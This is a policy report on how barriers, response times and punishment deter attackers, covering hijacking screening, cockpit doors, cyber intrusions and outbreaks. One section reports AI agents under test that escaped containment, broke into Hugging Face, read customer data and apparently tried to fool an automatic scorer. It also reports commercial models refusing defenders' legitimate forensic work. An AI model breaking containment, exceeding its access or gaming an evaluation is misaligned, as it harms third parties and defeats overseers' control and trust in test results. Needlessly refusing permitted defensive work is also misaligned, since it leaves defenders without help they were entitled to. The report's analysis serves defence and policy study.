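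Such studies can miss displacement. Evaluators usually look close to the protected area, but the Mexican car thefts moved across state borders, where a study of nearby streets would have missed them. Offenders may also move to places where no data are available, or switch to crimes that victims seldom report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites internet fraud as a switch that is hard to detect, and concludes that the figures may understate displacement. This is a serious gap for AI misuse, because a burglary study would count a burglar who switched to online fraud as a success.

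### When an attack mode closes

In the model, attackers stop using a method when even the best remaining target is worth less to them than their best alternative. The method becomes less valuable when more targets are protected, and also when attackers are unsure which ones are. What attackers do next depends on how good their substitutes are and how committed they are to attacking.

If attackers can see which targets are protected, coverage has to be almost complete before they give up, and the less each check costs, the closer to complete it must be. The car thief who paid 0.1 to check each car gave up when about 99% of cars were protected. At 0.001 per check, which is closer to the cost of software scanning the internet for unprotected systems, the thief would not give up until about 99.99% were protected. A public list of protected targets has a similar effect, since attackers can use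 it to see which ones to skip. Barriers built into every product or account are therefore more likely to stop a method of attack than barriers that each owner has to choose.

When only some targets are protected, hiding which ones can still deter attackers, but only if they risk something by picking a protected one. A car thief who picks a protected car risks jail, whereas a buyer can simply try another DNA supplier if the first only refuses the order. This may be why IFP expects little benefit until more than half of suppliers screen orders, even though it recommends keeping buyers unsure which ones do. Online, an attempt may take little money or effort and reveal little about the sender, so hidden protection deters few people unless someone traces the failed attempts.

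When attackers have a substitute, a mode of attack is easier to close because they leave it sooner, but closing it is less likely to reduce harm. In the hidden-tracker example, 6% coverage was enough to move the thief to another route worth 7, while ending the attacks required 16% coverage and no such alternative. Similarly, when one ingredient becomes scarce, illicit drug makers switch to another, which can keep the harm going.

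Sometimes offenders have no good substitute for the method a barrier blocks. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers who looked at a range of other crimes found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to them. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced robberies there without a visible rise in bank or other robberies. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which describes both cases, says such results occur partly because offenders prefer places and methods they know, and learning new ones takes effort.

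AI models could weaken that explanation. A fraudster who knows only one method could ask a model to explain another, so a method that was out of reach might become a near substitute. The evaluations in these reviews predate such models, so they cannot show how large the effect is. A model's explanation would help less where the new method also requires manual skill, trusted contacts or scarce materials.

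Commitment matters because more committed attackers place less value on lawful alternatives. A casual shoplifter may stop when the local supermarket improves its security, while someone stealing to pay for an addiction is more likely to look elsewhere. But the type of crime is a poor guide to commitment. After street closures and intensive policing at a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had worked there only because it was an easy way to earn money, and gave it up. Terrorists may be at the other extreme. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database, other terrorist attacks rose when airport screening reduced hijackings.

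## What screening and locked cockpit doors did to aircraft hijacking

Aircraft hijacking is an unusually full test of physical barriers because governments introduced the main ones on known dates and researchers have counted attempts from long before and after. Hijackings fell sharply, but some other kinds of terrorist attack became more common.

### The wave of 1968 to 1972

In the 1960s, people in the United States could walk from a taxi onto an aircraft without anyone checking their identity or searching their bags, the writer Brendan Koerner explained on the podcast 99% Invisible. The first hijacking of a US airliner was in May 1961, when a flight to Key West was diverted to Cuba. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) counts successful and failed attempts from then on.

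| Period | US airliners | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 19 |
| 1968–1972 | 124 | 174 |
| 1973–1976 | 11 | 56 |

Most early American hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. In 1969, 96% of them tried to get there, but by 1972 the share had fallen to 25%, partly because news had spread of how Cuba treated them. From late 1971, others demanded a ransom and a parachute. The first, known as D. B. Cooper, jumped with $200,000 and was never found. Seventeen people copied him, and all failed. Engineers modified the rear doors on the types of aircraft used for the jumps so that the doors would not open in flight.

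Barriers came slowly because the airlines resisted them. According to *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a task force in 1969 knowing that the airlines could block anything that inconvenienced their customers. In 1970 the airlines began using weapon detectors, but only on passengers who matched a behavioural profile, and armed air marshals began riding on selected flights. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970. According to the National Academies' history of the programme, an FAA rule of early 1972 required airlines to screen all passengers but let them choose among several methods, so an airline could comply by comparing passengers with the profile.

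From 5 January 1973, American airlines had to search every passenger and carry-on bag electronically for weapons. In February, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or punish hijackers, and the FAA required a police officer at every passenger checkpoint.

### How much the barriers contributed

US airliners had one hijacking in 1973. To estimate how many there would have been without screening, Landes used the years up to 1972 to relate hijackings to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then projected the numbers forward, assuming no universal screening and a capture rate stuck at its 1972 level. On that projection, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, on top of the 11 that took place. (His summary gives the upper figure as 67, but his cost estimates correspond to 60.)

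Screening added about $194 million to security costs over the period, in 1974 dollars. If screening was responsible for all the prevented hijackings, each one cost between $3.24 million and $4.74 million to prevent. If the agreement with Cuba caused the whole rise in captures after boarding, the cost could be as high as $9.25 million. These figures exclude the time passengers spent in queues. Landes calculated that the extra 26 cents per passenger was worth paying only if being hijacked was as bad for a passenger as losing between $77,000 and $219,000.

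Landes tested whether hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway, using hijackings abroad as a measure of the craze. He estimated that halving the foreign total for 1968 to 1972 would have been associated with 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings, and raising the American capture rate from its average of 45% to 80% with 68 to 78 fewer. If capture rates and hijackings were both just following the same fashion, American capture rates should also have appeared to affect hijackings abroad, but they had no detectable effect. The projection still depends on hijackers in 1975 behaving like those during the wave.

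*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) uses a larger dataset of 1,101 attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003, and analyses 826 of them, up to 1985, in detail. Its model estimates the hazard, or the rate at which new attempts occur, from the number of days between successive attempts. A coefficient b multiplies the rate by e^b, so a coefficient of −1.598 means that the rate fell to 20% of its earlier level. The table shows the estimated effect of the measures of January and February 1973.

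| Type of attempt | Number | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −0.949 (0.166) | −61% |
| From US airports | 265 | −1.598 (0.371) | −80% |
| From other airports | 556 | −0.653 (0.204) | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −0.967 (0.434) | −62% |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | −0.996 (0.184) | −63% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −0.644 (0.410) | −47% |

The hijacking rate outside the United States may have fallen because other countries were also installing metal detectors, or because the craze was passing. Even if the passing craze explains that whole fall, the American rate ended about 61% lower than it would have if it had fallen only as much as the rate elsewhere (0.20 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.39). The 1973 measures therefore probably had a large effect.

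The data cannot show which of those measures mattered most, because they came within a month of each other, but the earlier measures offer some clues. The 1972 rule, which let airlines choose how to screen, had no measurable benefit for flights from US airports. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers found metal detectors easier to notice than the earlier screening. Another possible reason is that screening by profile left most passengers unsearched, so a hijacker with a gun could still hope to board.

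Cuba's law took away hijackers' safe destination. Attempts to divert aircraft to Cuba became about a third less frequent, and their estimated chance of success fell from 86% to 50%.

A lower success rate may also have prevented further attempts. Dugan and colleagues found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successful ones, but not after a cluster of attempts when successes and failures were counted together. They cite an earlier estimate that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States prompted an average of two more attempts. After the 1973 measures, the chance of success on flights from US airports dropped from 30% to 5%, so potential imitators had few successes to copy.

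Some of the fall in recorded hijackings reflects interception rather than deterrence. The FAA counted a hijacking only if the person had got past the airport's security gate, so the figures leave out anyone guards caught with a gun at a checkpoint. The distinction matters for displacement because a would-be hijacker who stayed at home could still try another method, unlike one in jail.

### Terrorists and other hijackers

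The study by Dugan and colleagues leaves open whether screening deterred terrorists, although they concluded that the measures reduced hijackings by ordinary offenders and had no effect on terrorist ones. The rate of terrorist hijackings fell by an estimated 47%, but with only 123 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 76% to a rise of 17%. Chance could also easily explain the difference between the two groups, and Dugan and colleagues themselves call the support for it weak.

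*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) provides the best-known evidence that terrorists changed their methods. It applies a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, to quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. A term that switches on when a policy begins is used to estimate the policy's effect on both the attacks it targeted and other types. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) increased.

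In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares this switch to the way firms economise on scarce resources.

Embassies posed the same problem, since higher walls and more guards protect the building but diplomats still have to leave it. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) tested four policies, including security for US embassies and their staff, and found metal detectors the most successful. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who attacked people instead of protected facilities may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more human harm, which would be malign displacement.

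CrimeSolutions rates airport screening "Promising", but the rating covers only its effect on hijackings. It relies on a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, which combined five studies. Screening was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations. The review found no significant change in the total of hijackings and other attacks.

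That result is weaker than five studies would suggest. Four of them used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they were probably analysing many of the same events, and none covers the measures introduced after 2001. A total of incidents also counts a hijacking that ends peacefully the same as an assassination. Public Safety Canada notes in its summary of the review that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism.

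Later work found less uniform effects. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed the detectors. They found both displacement and diffusion of benefits, depending on the method, target and weapon.

These studies of displacement concern terrorists, who were a small minority of hijackers. Dugan and colleagues analysed 826 hijacking attempts, of which only 123 were terrorist, and only five of those 123 began at a US airport. Terrorists who wanted hostages or publicity could turn to other violent crimes, such as kidnapping an ambassador, but those crimes were no use to a man who wanted to get to Havana. Screening could therefore have permanently ended most American hijackings while moving many terrorists to other kinds of attack.

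### What metal detectors missed

Metal detectors are used to find the guns and knives that a hijacker would need to take over an aircraft. A bomber who wants to destroy the aircraft needs neither a gun nor control of the cockpit, so bombing was a separate method of attack that screening for metal had not stopped. In 1988, a bomb brought down Pan Am flight 103.

RAND's *Aviation Security* (2012), by the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins, counts eight attempts by terrorists to get a bomb on board a commercial aircraft between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 2012. All eight bombs got on board, but only two worked, both in Russia. The count excludes plots that police stopped before anyone reached an airport, such as one in 2006 against transatlantic flights. Jenkins regards the six failures as partial progress, because better detection has pushed bomb-makers towards smaller and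 less reliable devices.

Stopping bombs took additional barriers, which had their own drawbacks. After 2001, the United States began screening checked baggage for explosives. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) compared airports that introduced the screening at different times and found that it reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and by about 9% on flights from the fifty busiest airports.

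### What a locked door takes away

The hijackers of 11 September got past screening and took control of four airliners with knives and pepper spray. Crews and passengers were reluctant to fight back because until then a hijacking had usually meant a detour or a long negotiation. For years, American policy had been not to physically resist hijackers bound for Cuba.

By 2003, airlines serving the United States had to fit hardened cockpit doors, at $30,000 to $50,000 each. While screening tries to keep weapons off the aircraft, a locked door denies the attacker control of it, even if he has a weapon that nobody thought to search for. Nearly every hijacker needs that control, whether to reach Havana, escape with a ransom or hit a building. The door does not protect against a bomb, and because a hijacker can still threaten people in the cabin, it also depends on pilots keeping it shut.

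RAND credits the doors, and passengers who now fight back, with greatly reducing the threat of hijacking. This is plausible, but nobody can test it the way Dugan and colleagues tested metal detectors, because the doors were introduced alongside better intelligence, stricter screening and a complete change in what passengers expect from a hijacker. Hijackings in the United States were also already rare, with none between 1992 and 1999, so a few years without one after 2003 would be weak evidence that the doors worked.

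A strong barrier can make an older one unnecessary. Once locked cockpit doors were in place, Kip Hawley, then head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), wanted screeners to stop searching for small sharp objects. Congress refused. RAND attributes the refusal to politicians' fear of being seen to relax any security measure.

### Which extra layers pay for themselves

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, asked whether three further barriers against a repeat of the 2001 attacks are worth their cost: a light secondary barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit whenever the door opens in flight, pilots who carry guns, and air marshals in the cabin.

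They started with the barriers already in place. Eleven layers act before boarding, from intelligence work to the checkpoint, and each has an assumed 10% chance of stopping a plot. On board, passengers have a 5% chance, the crew 10%, other police officers who happen to be on the flight 1% and the hardened door 75%. With the product rule for independent barriers, the chance of stopping the plot is

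1 − 0.9^11 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25 = 93%

The door does far more than any other single layer in this sum. Without it, the total would be about 73%.

A further barrier can only act on the remaining 7%. Stewart and Mueller assumed that the secondary barrier stops 75% of the plots that reach it. Armed pilots and air marshals stop nearly all hijackers if they are on the flight, but armed pilots are on only about 25% of flights. Marshals are on roughly 5%, which Stewart and Mueller raised to 10% because the service tries to choose flights at higher risk. A measure pays for itself when

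attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss from one attack × added share of plots stopped)

For the secondary barrier, with a loss of $50 billion, this is $13.5 million ÷ ($50 billion × 0.05), or 0.54% a year. The table shows the results for each measure, using costs from about 2011.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Added share of plots stopped | Attacks at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barrier | $13.5 million | 5 percentage points | One in 200 years (0.5% a year) |
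| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | One in 50 years (2% a year) |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 a year (240%) |
| Secondary barrier, twice the armed pilots, a quarter of the marshals' budget | $357.5 million | 6 points | One in 8 years (12% a year) |

Restoring the marshals' full budget in the last row would cost another $900 million a year and stop only 0.1% more plots. The marshals' break-even point is as low as 2.4 attacks a year only because Stewart and Mueller rounded their contribution up from about 0.7 percentage points to 1. Without the rounding, it would be 3.6 attacks a year.

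These thresholds are rates of all plots, because the added shares in the table include the 93% of plots that other layers already stop. Stewart and Mueller call them rates of "otherwise successful" attacks, which could be misread as only the attacks that would beat every other layer. If only those attacks count, marshals stop about 10% of them and break even at $1.2 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 0.1), or 0.24 a year. That is one attack every four years, a much more plausible rate than 2.4 a year. The thresholds for the secondary barrier and armed pilots fall by the same factor, so marshals remain by far the worst value.

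The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The chances of success are judgements rather than measurements, and the loss could be as low as $10 billion, which would make every threshold five times as high. Stewart and Mueller also acknowledge that the layers aren't fully independent. For example, a marshal is more likely to win a fight if screening keeps guns off the aircraft. But marshals cost about 90 times as much as the secondary barrier and stop fewer plots, and no plausible change to the assumptions reverses that.

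### Trains, buses and airport entrances

By RAND's count, between the 2001 attacks and the end of 2011, terrorists worldwide attacked airliners and airports 75 times, killing 157 people. They attacked trains and buses nearly 2,000 times, killing about 4,000. These figures seem to support the common claim that terrorists kept away from aircraft and attacked trains, buses and airport entrances instead.

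These figures compare two kinds of target over a single period, so they can't show that attackers moved from one to the other. Trains and buses may have been the more frequent targets before screening too, since there are many of them and anyone can board. The totals also combine groups in different countries, and most of those groups may never have considered attacking an aircraft. Evidence of displacement would be a rise in attacks on trains after aviation security tightened, and a larger rise than in places where security had not changed. The evidence would be stronger if the attacks came from groups that had attacked aircraft before.

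The fall in attacks on aviation also has more than one cause. In the 1970s, terrorists tried to hijack or bomb an airliner about once a month, and attempts have steadily declined since. RAND attributes this partly to better security and partly to the disappearance of groups that had focused on aircraft. The part of the decline due to groups disbanding does not reflect a shift to other targets, such as railways.

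The targets of plots inside the United States are more suggestive of displacement. Jihadist plotters there considered subways, synagogues, shopping malls and army recruiting offices, but RAND found no plot that involved taking weapons or explosives through airport screening. The plotters knew about the checkpoints and may have chosen other targets because of them, but they might have preferred those targets anyway.

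Attacks on the public parts of airports are a more specific test of whether screening only moves attacks elsewhere, because attackers can reach these areas without passing the checkpoint. In 2011 a suicide bomber killed 37 people in the baggage hall of Moscow's Domodedovo airport. Such attacks are uncommon. *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2014) reports 20 attacks on airports in the United States and Europe from 1998 to 2011, which killed 64 people, and 31 attacks on aircraft. Attacks on airports and aircraft together made up only 0.5% of all terrorist attacks. Of 53 Islamist plots against the United States after 2001, only two included an airport facility among their targets.

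These numbers are evidence against a large shift of attacks to the terminal doors. They don't rule out a small one, because the count starts 25 years after universal screening and there is no earlier level to compare it with. Enders and Sandler's time series is better evidence than any of these totals on whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack, because it covers several kinds before and after the barrier.

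### Why screening worked as well as it did

Screening suits air travel because every passenger has to pass through a small number of gates before boarding, and the United States has only about 450 commercial airports. A railway with open platforms at every stop would need far more checkpoints, and travellers would be less willing to wait at them.

Screening was also universal within the country, so a hijacker couldn't avoid it by choosing another airline or a quieter airport, the way a car thief can avoid a tracker by choosing another car. Attackers had more opportunity where screening depended on other governments. Before 2001, in all but one of the terrorist hijackings and in the bombings of US airliners, the attackers smuggled their weapons or bombs onto the plane abroad. The recent attempts that RAND describes also began abroad.

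Screeners did not have to be perfect because, as RAND points out, a terrorist gets only one try and risks being arrested at the checkpoint and exposing the rest of the group.

Finally, screeners were looking for a physical object, so they didn't have to guess what a passenger intended, as the behavioural profile had tried to do. They could take guns from everyone because almost nobody needs one on a flight, and losing it barely inconveniences honest travellers. But screening could only stop weapons it could detect, and a metal detector can't find a bomb that contains no metal.

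## Response teams and the time they need

Airport checkpoints and air marshals can stop a hijacker without waiting for help to arrive. Most guarded sites instead use fences and doors to slow an intruder until guards arrive from elsewhere. These barriers work only if the delay left after detection is longer than the time responders need. Engineers who protect nuclear sites call this the principle of timely detection, and it also helps explain what responders can do about computer intrusions and disease outbreaks.

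### The timing rule

Suppose a thief needs 4 minutes to cut through a fence and then 3 minutes to cut through a vault door. The guards need 6 minutes to arrive. A sensor outside the fence gives them 7 minutes, so they arrive with a minute to spare. A sensor between the fence and the door gives them 3 minutes, so they arrive 3 minutes late.

The *critical detection point* is the last sensor on the intruder's path where the remaining delay still exceeds the response time. Here it is the sensor outside the fence. The 6-minute response time must include the time to decide whether the alarm is real. If foxes often set off the sensor, so a guard first spends 2 minutes checking a camera, the response takes 8 minutes and even the outer sensor detects the intruder too late.

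Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed methods for evaluating such systems in the 1970s. Its formula is

effectiveness = chance of interruption × chance of neutralisation

Interruption means that the responders arrive before the intruder has finished. Neutralisation means that, having arrived in time, they overcome the intruder. If the sensors are independent and detect an intruder with probabilities d₁, d₂ and so on, then

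chance of interruption = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

This product includes only the sensors up to the critical detection point. Later sensors may show the guards what happened, but too late for them to prevent it.

Suppose the outer sensor detects half of intruders, the inner one detects 90%, and guards who arrive in time win 80% of the time. The table compares four ways to improve the site.

| Change | Minutes left after outer / inner sensor | Chance of interruption | Effectiveness |
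|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 3 | 50% | 40% |
| Inner sensor that never misses | 7 / 3 | 50% | 40% |
| Fence that takes 4 minutes longer | 11 / 3 | 50% | 40% |
| Vault door that takes 4 minutes longer | 11 / 7 | 95% | 76% |
| Guards who arrive in 2 minutes | 7 / 3 | 95% | 76% |

The better inner sensor and the stronger fence don't make the site any more effective. Adding the same 4 minutes of delay at the vault door nearly doubles the site's effectiveness, because the delay comes after both sensors and gives the response team enough time to act on an alarm from the inner one.

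The time available also depends on what the intruder wants. A saboteur is finished once the damage is done, but a thief still has to carry the material out, which gives the guards more time to respond.

### Intruders in computer networks

Someone who steals data over a network has it as soon as the transfer ends. The owner cannot recall the copy, and there is no physical escape for a response team to interrupt. A response after that can help only if harmful steps remain, such as copying more files, spreading to other systems or encrypting everything to demand a ransom.

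Criminals have become much faster at these steps. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and movement onto another system. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 minutes in 2024, judging by the company's statement that speed rose by 65%. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. In one intrusion CrowdStrike investigated, the intruder began moving data out of the network within four minutes of first access.

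Defenders usually take far longer to notice. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The median time from break-in to detection was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. In 52% of cases the victims found the first evidence themselves, up from 43%. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the longer median to intruders who hide in equipment at the edge of a network, where there is often no monitoring.

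Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes, but the figures come from different companies and different sets of incidents. Mandiant's cases leave out intrusions that a victim's own staff stopped at once, which would lower the median, and intrusions that nobody has found yet, which would raise it. Both companies also sell security services. Even so, the gap is large enough that most victims in Mandiant's cases probably had no chance to stop the first spread.

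A response team that doesn't stop an intruder from reaching a second computer may still have time to prevent later damage, including a ransom demand. The intruder often still has to find the valuable files or gain control of more machines. Measures that make it harder to move around inside a network, such as extra authentication for administrators, give the team more time, as the stronger vault door does.

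One of these gaps has almost disappeared. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group that steals or encrypts the data. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's software in advance. Defenders who received an alert about a minor infection used to have hours before the more dangerous group arrived. Kutscher now advises them to treat such alerts as urgent.

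It isn't clear how much of the acceleration is due to AI. CrowdStrike links the shorter breakout times to attackers' use of AI. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and blames most of them on ordinary human and system failures. Installing software in advance, for example, doesn't require an AI model.

Recovery is the last chance to limit the harm. A company with intact backups can restore its files without paying a ransom, so ransomware groups have started attacking the backups too. Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from the main network, in a form nobody can alter. Slow detection can also undermine the clean-up. Many organisations keep activity logs for 90 days, but some intruders have stayed hidden for nearly 400, so the record of how they got in is gone by the time anyone looks.

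Owners usually can't undo a theft of information, but they can cancel a stolen password or access key, which makes the thief's copy worthless. A password is useful only while a system accepts it, whereas a stolen weapon design is just as useful after the owner discovers the theft.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, very fast attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the timing of the response is unusually well documented. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, rather than a person misusing AI. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full hacking ability. The remaining barriers were OpenAI's containment, which failed, and the defences of the companies the agents reached.

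Most of the dates in the table come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The two exact times come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main phase of the attack begins |
| 9, 02:28 UTC | First action that Hugging Face could reconstruct |
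| 11–13 | The attack peaks, over a weekend and the following Monday |
| 13, 14:14 UTC | Last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

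Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Some took place on other companies' systems. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's own account, the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, which suggests they got in around Saturday 11 July.

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, detection took about two days. That is faster than Mandiant's 14-day median, but slow against an attacker that could act thousands of times in a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

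AI helped detect the attack by sorting real warnings from the daily noise. Hugging Face also wanted to use AI to analyse the record of the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The refusals delayed the defenders, while the attacking agents were running with reduced refusals. Hugging Face recommends that other companies have a suitable model ready before an incident, though it does not argue against safeguards on hosted models.

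Hugging Face closed the weakness that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs. The agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test they were taking, as well as some internal data and records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and software that its users download.

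The response therefore came too late to protect the data. It removed the agents before they did anything worse, but it may not have prevented further damage, because the agents may not have been trying to do any. Hugging Face believed that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which examined the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both goals are narrow. A human attacker with the same access might have tampered with software that many other organisations use.

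OpenAI could have ended the attack at its source by shutting down the test, but its alert came six days after the last recorded action. Forlini reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own systems. When an attacker runs a model on private hardware, no developer is watching, so the victim's own detection would matter even more.

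### Outbreaks of disease

A biological attack leaves more time for a response than a data theft, because much of the harm comes after the release. People who inhale a pathogen take days or weeks to fall ill, and if the disease is contagious, most of the eventual victims have not yet been exposed. Doctors and public health agencies can therefore still act as a barrier after the attacker has completed every step.

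The timing rule can be applied to the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which involved a disease that does not normally spread between people. The first letters were postmarked 18 September, and doctors confirmed the first case 16 days later, on 4 October. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Thousands who might have been exposed took antibiotics, which can prevent the disease if started before symptoms appear. The delay in this case is the incubation period, which has to be longer than the time needed to recognise the attack and distribute the drugs.

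With a contagious disease, lateness has a compounding cost. If cases double every d days, a delay of t days multiplies them by

2^(t ÷ d)

If cases double every 5 days, detecting an outbreak 10 days earlier lets responders start with a quarter as many cases. Detection can take months. The first known patient in West Africa's Ebola epidemic fell ill in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. Public health agencies now often use a target called 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven more to complete the first response.

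New vaccines take longer still. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days. But if cases double every 5 days, 100 cases become about 100 million in 100 days. If isolation and other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only 3,200. Simpler measures therefore have to slow the outbreak until a new vaccine is ready.

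A stockpiled countermeasure avoids most of this wait. Vaccination within about three days of exposure usually prevents smallpox, whose symptoms take one to two weeks to appear. A stockpile helps only against a disease somebody has prepared for, and only if health workers find the exposed people in time.

Isolating patients can be enough to end an outbreak if each patient then infects fewer than one other person on average. Health agencies stopped SARS without a vaccine after it infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003. Patients were usually most infectious after they had become visibly ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they had symptoms. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, half of them before symptoms start, even perfect isolation from the first symptom leaves 1.5 new infections per patient, and the outbreak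 keeps growing. Responders then need to find infections earlier, by testing or tracing contacts.

These outbreaks are evidence about what limits harm, but not about what deters attackers. An attacker who wants mass casualties has less reason to try if a quick response would probably keep the number low. This effect, called deterrence by denial, is hard to observe because people who give up on such plans rarely say so. It also depends on the attacker knowing about the preparations and believing they would work. Someone who wants to cause panic or kill a few particular people has less reason to be discouraged. The anthrax letters killed five people but caused enormous disruption.

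### When a response ends an attack mode

A response can end an attack mode only if it arrives before attackers get what they want, and does so often enough to make other options more attractive. Take the earlier attacker, who has one route worth 10, another worth 7 and honest work worth 2, and assume that a failed attempt yields nothing and carries no penalty. At 40% effectiveness, the guarded site in the table reduces the first route's value from 10 to 6, so the attacker switches to the other route. If that route is closed too, the attacker keeps trying the site until its effectiveness exceeds 80%. At 76%, the site stops most intruders, but an attempt is still worth 2.4, which is more than honest work. A risk of later prosecution would lower the 80% threshold.

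If attackers get what they want before the responders arrive, the response reduces the victim's losses without making the method less attractive. A data thief who copies the important files in four minutes has succeeded, even if the company cuts off access a minute later. Ransomware is easier to discourage, because the criminals are paid only if the victim cannot recover. If most victims could restore their systems quickly, they would have little reason to pay, although groups that also steal data could still threaten to publish it.

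## Deterring attackers by the risk of being caught

The guarded site in the last example stopped 76% of intruders, but an attempt was worth 2.4 to an attacker who could earn 2 from honest work. Suppose every attempt also carries a 1% chance of a prison term that the attacker counts as a loss of 50. The attempt is then worth 1.9, so honest work pays better and the attacks end. Police can therefore deter attackers while catching few of them, as long as they are able to catch some.

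### Denial and punishment

The distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment comes from nuclear strategy, where the American political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, worked it out. An attacker who weighs up both can expect to gain

p × G − q × L

where p is the chance of success, G the gain, q the chance of capture and L the penalty. Denial lowers p, while punishment works through q and L. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the attack makes sense only if the result is positive.

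Suppose a successful attack gains the attacker 10 (G), the chance of success is 80% (p), the chance of capture is 5% (q) and the penalty is 80 (L). The attack's expected value to the attacker is 8 − 4 = 4. Halving the chance of success, doubling the chance of capture or doubling the penalty would each reduce that value to zero.

Punishment requires somebody to identify and find the attacker, which a lock does not. Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes, since q in this calculation is the attacker's own estimate. A police force that catches many offenders but doesn't publicize it may deter few others.

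### Certainty and severity

Doubling q has the same effect as doubling L in the formula, but not on real offenders. The certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (NIJ, 2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Department of Justice that draws on the work of the criminologist Daniel Nagin. Nagin's review for economists, *Deterrence* (2013), reports that studies of police numbers and deployment consistently find a deterrent effect, while making long prison sentences even longer has at most a modest effect.

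Later reviews agree more about the certainty of punishment than about its swiftness. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks certainty first, swiftness second and severity last. Nagin's later review chapter, also called *Deterrence*, casts more doubt on swiftness, because someone who faces prison may rationally prefer to get the sentence over with.

The chapter gives one explanation for why severity is a weak deterrent: being caught has costs that don't depend on the sentence, such as other people's disapproval. Suppose that 50 of the penalty of 80 comes from disgrace and a lost job, and only 30 from the prison term. Doubling the prison term raises L to 110, and the attack is still worth 2.5. Doubling the chance of capture instead also doubles the expected cost of the disgrace and the lost job, which reduces the attack's worth to zero.

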